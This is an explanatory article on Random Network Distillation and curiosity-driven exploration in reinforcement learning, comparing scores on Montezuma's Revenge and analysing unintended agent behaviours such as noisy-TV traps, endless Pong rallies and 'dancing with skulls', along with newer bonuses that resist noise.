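This tested the RND bonus, not the full method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in an earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that their implementation left out the other techniques critical to RND's final score. For example, they used a discount factor of 0.99, whereas Burda and colleagues had found that 0.999 for extrinsic rewards greatly improved performance. They also trained for about a tenth as long. When they extended training to one billion frames, RND was the only method that continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge.

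The pseudo-counts were at a disadvantage too, because the test left out the Monte Carlo update that had made them effective in earlier work. Ali Taïga and colleagues expected that RND's additional techniques might help other bonuses, and Choi and colleagues' score of 11,618 supports this. RND's high score is therefore good evidence for combining a novelty bonus with careful handling of the two reward streams and a lot of training, but weak evidence that RND measures novelty better than counting does.

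### Later scores on the game

RND soon lost its lead. In November 2018, Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reported an average of over 400,000 points and a best score of over 2,000,000. On the same day, Irpan (2018) wrote in *go explore* that the results were already controversial.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It resets the emulator to one of them, explores from there and adds any new places to the archive. Resetting returns it instantly to the edge of what it has explored, whereas an RND agent has to play its way back after every game over. After exploring, Go-Explore trains a policy on the best routes it has found, using the same backward method that OpenAI had applied to a human demonstration.

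Both of Uber's headline scores used resets and domain knowledge, which here means facts about the game that the researchers supplied, such as the character's room and position. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791, but it still used resets and explored a deterministic version of the game. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with RND's.

DeepMind's Never Give Up (2020) kept RND but combined it with a second measure of novelty. The RND bonus for a room fades as the agent revisits it over the course of training, and it doesn't reset between games. The second measure resets each game because it compares the current state only with earlier states from the same game. Never Give Up multiplies the two, which rewards the agent for exploring widely in every game and gives it an extra reward for reaching places it has rarely seen during training. DeepMind's next agent, Agent57,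 kept this combination.

Agents of this kind did not score much higher than RND on Montezuma's Revenge. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* lists a mean of 9,429 for MEME, the successor to Agent57, and about 14,500 for BYOL-Hindsight, a prediction-error method designed to handle randomness. Both scores are within the range RND reached with 1,024 parallel games.

The same paper, by Mhammedi and Cohan of Google Research, reports a much higher score from an agent that uses RND differently. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs many copies of the game, and each copy takes mostly random actions for a few steps at a time. The program then picks the surviving copy with the most points, using the RND error to break ties. Copies that have lost a life restart from the chosen copy's position. No policy learns to pursue the bonus. When the researchers removed the RND error from the selection,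 exploration failed.

This search took at most 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge and found routes worth 98,249 points on average. The researchers then used the backward method to train policies on those routes. With sticky actions, the policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best of ten training runs averaged 263,111. On Pitfall!, where the original RND agent had scored −3, the average score was 101,972.

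| Method | Mean score | Resets during training | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, main comparison | 8,152 | No | No |
| MEME | 9,429 | No | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | No | No |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | 196,312 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore, 2018 announcement | over 400,000 | Yes | Yes |

The high scores of Go-With-Uncertainty suggest that the main obstacle in 2018 was training a policy to follow a signal that kept changing and to find its way back from the start of each new game, rather than the RND error itself. Resets in a simulator remove much of that difficulty, but they are seldom available in the physical world. The researchers also had to treat one more kind of state as a failure so that the search would not exploit a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

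General-purpose language models that can read images have done poorly on the game so far. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o without any training on the game. The model identified the goal of getting the key but couldn't carry out the necessary moves and scored 0.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 other Atari games. The games paused while the models were thinking, so slow responses weren't penalized. Even so, PPO agents, each trained on a single game, ranked first in 14 of the 16 games that had one. The models often misjudged how objects were moving, which would also be a serious handicap when dodging the rolling skull in Montezuma's Revenge. But Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how well those models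 would play Montezuma's Revenge.

### Where researchers use RND now

Researchers still commonly compare new exploration methods with RND. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with RND on four classic exploration problems and six Atari games, and *TABX* (2026) uses RND as the representative exploration method in a simulator of battles between teams of agents. On Montezuma's Revenge, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* found that RND needed 50 million steps to make real progress, while its own method needed 20 million.

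Other researchers use RND as a component. Diaz-Bone and colleagues keep its basic mechanism but replace the single random target with a collection of specially constructed ones. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies the bonus to small language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. Its predictors take the language model's internal activations as input instead of game frames, so the bonus rewards unfamiliar internal states. The researchers chose RND because they found it especially effective among the novelty bonuses their method could use.

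## What did curious agents do that nobody intended?

In August 2018, two months before the RND paper, Burda, Edwards and colleagues published *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a study of agents trained in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which one agent controls both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents never received the game's score. Their only reward was forward-dynamics curiosity, which the researchers calculated mainly from compressed descriptions of the screen.

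The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, so death was "just another transition" to them. The signal was left out because it can reveal much of the task. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and an agent that earns a point for each step it survives will score well even though its reward doesn't depend on hitting bricks. A prediction error is never negative, so a curiosity bonus that stopped at "game over" would partly reward survival.

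The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when a network trained to guess the agent's actions described the screen, and in 70% when a fixed random network did. The study's appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, but the curious agents had no information about points. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

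Burda and colleagues suggested that much of the agents' success came from how the games were designed. Designers make good play lead to new things, which keeps people interested and also raises prediction error. In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so the agent scores points as a by-product of making the screen harder to predict. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing a game's design. Atlantis and Ice Hockey were exceptions, where curious agents did worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with exploration or because the agents explored inefficiently.

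### Long rallies and flashing scoreboards

A Pong player scores by getting the ball past the opponent, which ends the rally. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. The background began to cycle through random colours, and the game stopped responding to the agent's actions.

The score meant nothing in that version, since the agent was playing against itself. But OpenAI reported that an agent facing the game's built-in opponent also tried to prolong the game rather than win it. Its games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. Presumably the model made more prediction errors while the ball was in play than after a rally ended.

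In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the score. OpenAI attributed this to the scoreboard's flashing after a strike, which is hard to predict. Reward clipping may also have handicapped the agents trained on the score. If clipping makes ten pins worth no more than one, those agents have little reason to aim for a strike.

The agents in the August study also learned to avoid dying, although dying carried no penalty. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. If a game opened with a scene that changed at random, the same curiosity bonus could reward an agent for dying.

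### Dancing with skulls

RND agents trained on the score as well as on novelty, but they developed a different habit. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" in the RND paper and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

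"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience, which means the predictor still makes large errors on them. The paper's plot of the bonus during one episode fits this explanation: eight of the labelled spikes were narrow escapes from an enemy, and four were lost lives. The reward design probably contributed too. When no more points are within reach, the agent can increase only the bonus, and because the intrinsic return continues into the next game, dying does little to reduce it.

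Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. An agent that keeps jumping over a skull gives the predictor more of those rare frames to learn from, so the bonus should fade. The agent may have died often enough to keep the frames rare, or the predictor may have been slow to fit them. The RND paper reports no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

### A television in a maze

The noisy-TV problem had long been a thought experiment. It didn't appear in the August study's games, so the researchers built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. An agent trained only on that point never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time.

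The researchers then added a TV and gave the agent an extra action that switched the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

Suppose the TV has ten equally likely channels, and represent each by a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the channel that is showing and 0 for the rest. The best prediction before a switch is 0.1 for every channel. Its squared error is always

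(1 − 0.1)² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9,

so a forward-dynamics agent can collect 0.9 per switch forever, even after it has seen every channel thousands of times.

The TV slowed learning with both of the screen descriptions the researchers tried. One came from the action-guessing network, which Pathak and colleagues had designed to ignore changes unrelated to the agent's actions. But the agent was changing the channel itself, so representing the TV would help the network guess which action the agent had taken.

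### How sticky actions created a noisy TV

OpenAI expected fewer problems in Montezuma's Revenge, which is largely deterministic. For the RND paper, the researchers built a comparison agent that differed from RND only in its prediction task. Its predictor received the current frame and the action, and predicted the random network's output for the next frame. After training, this agent moved back and forth between two rooms.

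The cause was sticky actions, which the researchers had added to prevent memorisation. When the agent tries to step out of a room, it may enter the next one, or the game may repeat an earlier action and leave it where it is. Suppose it crosses with probability 0.75, and the squared distance between the outputs for the two rooms is D. The best prediction lies between the two outputs, and its average squared error is 0.75 × 0.25 × D, or about 0.19D. A repeated action in the middle of a room shifts the character only slightly, but at the boundary it determines which room appears on the screen. D is therefore likely to be large there, which would explain why the agent settled at a doorway.

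This agent's average of 400 points was less than a sixth of what PPO scored without any bonus. On Private Eye, where the researchers saw similar behaviour, it scored 33, also below PPO alone. It did well on Venture, though, where its 1,712 was close to RND's score.

RND avoids this trap because it doesn't have to predict which room comes next, and the agent has seen both rooms many times.

### Is RND immune?

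OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem" without accounting for fresh noise inside the frame. How much this matters depends on what the TV shows.

With ten channels, RND does well. Each channel soon becomes familiar and its bonus fades, while the forward-dynamics agent still collects 0.9 per switch.

An experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes close to this case. One room of a small grid world had an extra, meaningless number that varied at random, which brought the total to 371 states. An agent using PPO and RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL, a goal-directed method, but the noise didn't trap it. Its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

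Endless static is a harder case because the agent will practically never see the same picture twice. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ pictures, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The bonus can fade only if training on some screens of static teaches the predictor to match the target on others.

Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half had a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started just inside the noisy right half and moved for 35,000 steps while a world model learned to predict the pattern at each position. The researchers measured the model's average error on the learnable left half. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

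| Bonus | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |

When RND received the pixels, as it does in Atari, the agent spent nearly all its time with the static, and the world model did barely better than guessing. When RND received the agent's position instead, the bonus behaved like a visit count and the agent was able to leave the static. It still spent almost half its time in the noisy half, because an unfamiliar position earns a bonus whether or not there is anything to learn there.

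The result shows that RND isn't immune to static in general, but it is weak evidence of how badly static would affect a full-scale agent. The networks were small, the agent chose its moves from a simple table of average rewards, and half the world was noise. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it spent in the noisy half. But the random agent spent more time there and finished with less than half the error, so something else must also affect the error.

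*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested RND with noise that the agent could trigger. It used three noisy tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds with rooms, doors and keys. In two of them, the floor took on new random colours whenever the agent used the otherwise useless "drop" action. In the third, the same action changed the colour of an orb. RND agents almost never completed any of the three tasks. These agents calculated the RND bonus on a world model's internal states during short imagined plans, so the method differed somewhat from OpenAI's.

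Noise hurt RND much less on a nine-button puzzle, where pressing the centre button changed the robot arm's colours. RND kept most of the coverage it had achieved without the noise. One possible reason is that the agent had to press a button to see new colours, and pressing buttons is also how it explores the puzzle.

### Newer bonuses that resist noise

Recent methods try to reward the agent only for what it can still learn. Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic does this by training a second network, the critic, alongside the world model. After each step, the world model predicts the result, trains on it and predicts it again. The critic learns to predict the error that remains after training. The reward is the original error minus the critic's estimate. On static, both are about 7.07, so the reward is close to zero.

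The critic can learn quickly because it predicts only the size of the error, not what the screen will show. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps. If the estimate is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data to correct the estimate. A version given the true noise level reached an error of 1.736, the best possible result, and the learned critic came fairly close to it. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in the grid world.

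*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement more directly. A second network predicts the size of the error that the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. The method uses an expected error because the error on any single noisy event can rise or fall by chance.

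The researchers tested Learning Progress Monitoring in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states. One version had a wall that showed random pixels, and another replaced the agent's view with a random photograph when it stood idle. Across the noisy and noise-free versions, the method visited an average of 1,347.6 states, 7.6% more than the next best method. Its advantage came from the noisy versions. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 states, based on the reported averages, while the best rival visited 1,276.

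They also used Mountain Car, a simple control task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. In their version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation. The table shows how many of the task's 100 regions each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
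| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |

Noise hurt Learning Progress Monitoring the least, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between runs. RND explored the least of the three even without noise.

Joseph and colleagues' method, Conditional Information Gain, uses disagreement among five models. When an outcome is random, all five learn to predict the same average, so their disagreement disappears even though their errors don't. The method also avoids paying twice for the same uncertainty within an imagined plan of 15 steps. The reward for a step is

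r = log(D + N − P),

where D is the disagreement at that step, N is an estimate of the noise, and P is the part of D that earlier steps in the plan already account for. Suppose D is 7 and N is 1. The first such step earns log 8, or about 2.1. If the next step involves exactly the same disagreement, P is 7²/8, or about 6.1, and the reward falls to about 0.6.

Joseph and colleagues compared seven methods on twelve tasks, five of them with noise, using five runs per method and task. Conditional Information Gain had the best overall score. On the noisy MiniGrid tasks, only this method and Plan2Explore, an earlier method based on the same kind of disagreement, succeeded more than a handful of times. The test worlds, which included a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm, were richer than those in the other two methods' main experiments. However, the researchers warn that Conditional Information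 Gain may require too much computation for plans lasting hundreds of steps.

They also call disagreement methods immune to this kind of noise "by construction", which repeats OpenAI's mistake. Plan2Explore covered less of the robot's maze when its walls changed colour at random, and the ensemble in Mountain Car lost a third of its coverage. The predictions of five models converge on noise only after the models have trained on enough of it, and an agent can waste a lot of time before then.

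### What the bonus paid for

The agents in these experiments did what their rewards encouraged. The researchers wanted them to explore, but rewarded them for prediction error or unfamiliar frames, and it was hard to foresee how those rewards would lead to other behavior. The same kind of bonus led to good play in Super Mario Bros. and endless rallies in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, a change to the controls that was meant to make the test fairer let the forward-dynamics agent earn reward without exploring.

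The score was not a reliable sign of these problems. In Bowling, the agent scored high even though it was probably pursuing a flashing scoreboard. In Pong, the length of the games was more informative than the points. The RND researchers discovered the dancing by watching their agent play.

Fixing a bonus also means deciding more precisely which novelty to reward. Giving RND the agent's position solved the static problem in the grid world, but only because the designers already knew that position mattered and the pixels in half the cells did not. Rewarding improvement requires less knowledge of the environment, but it again requires a world model, which RND did not need.
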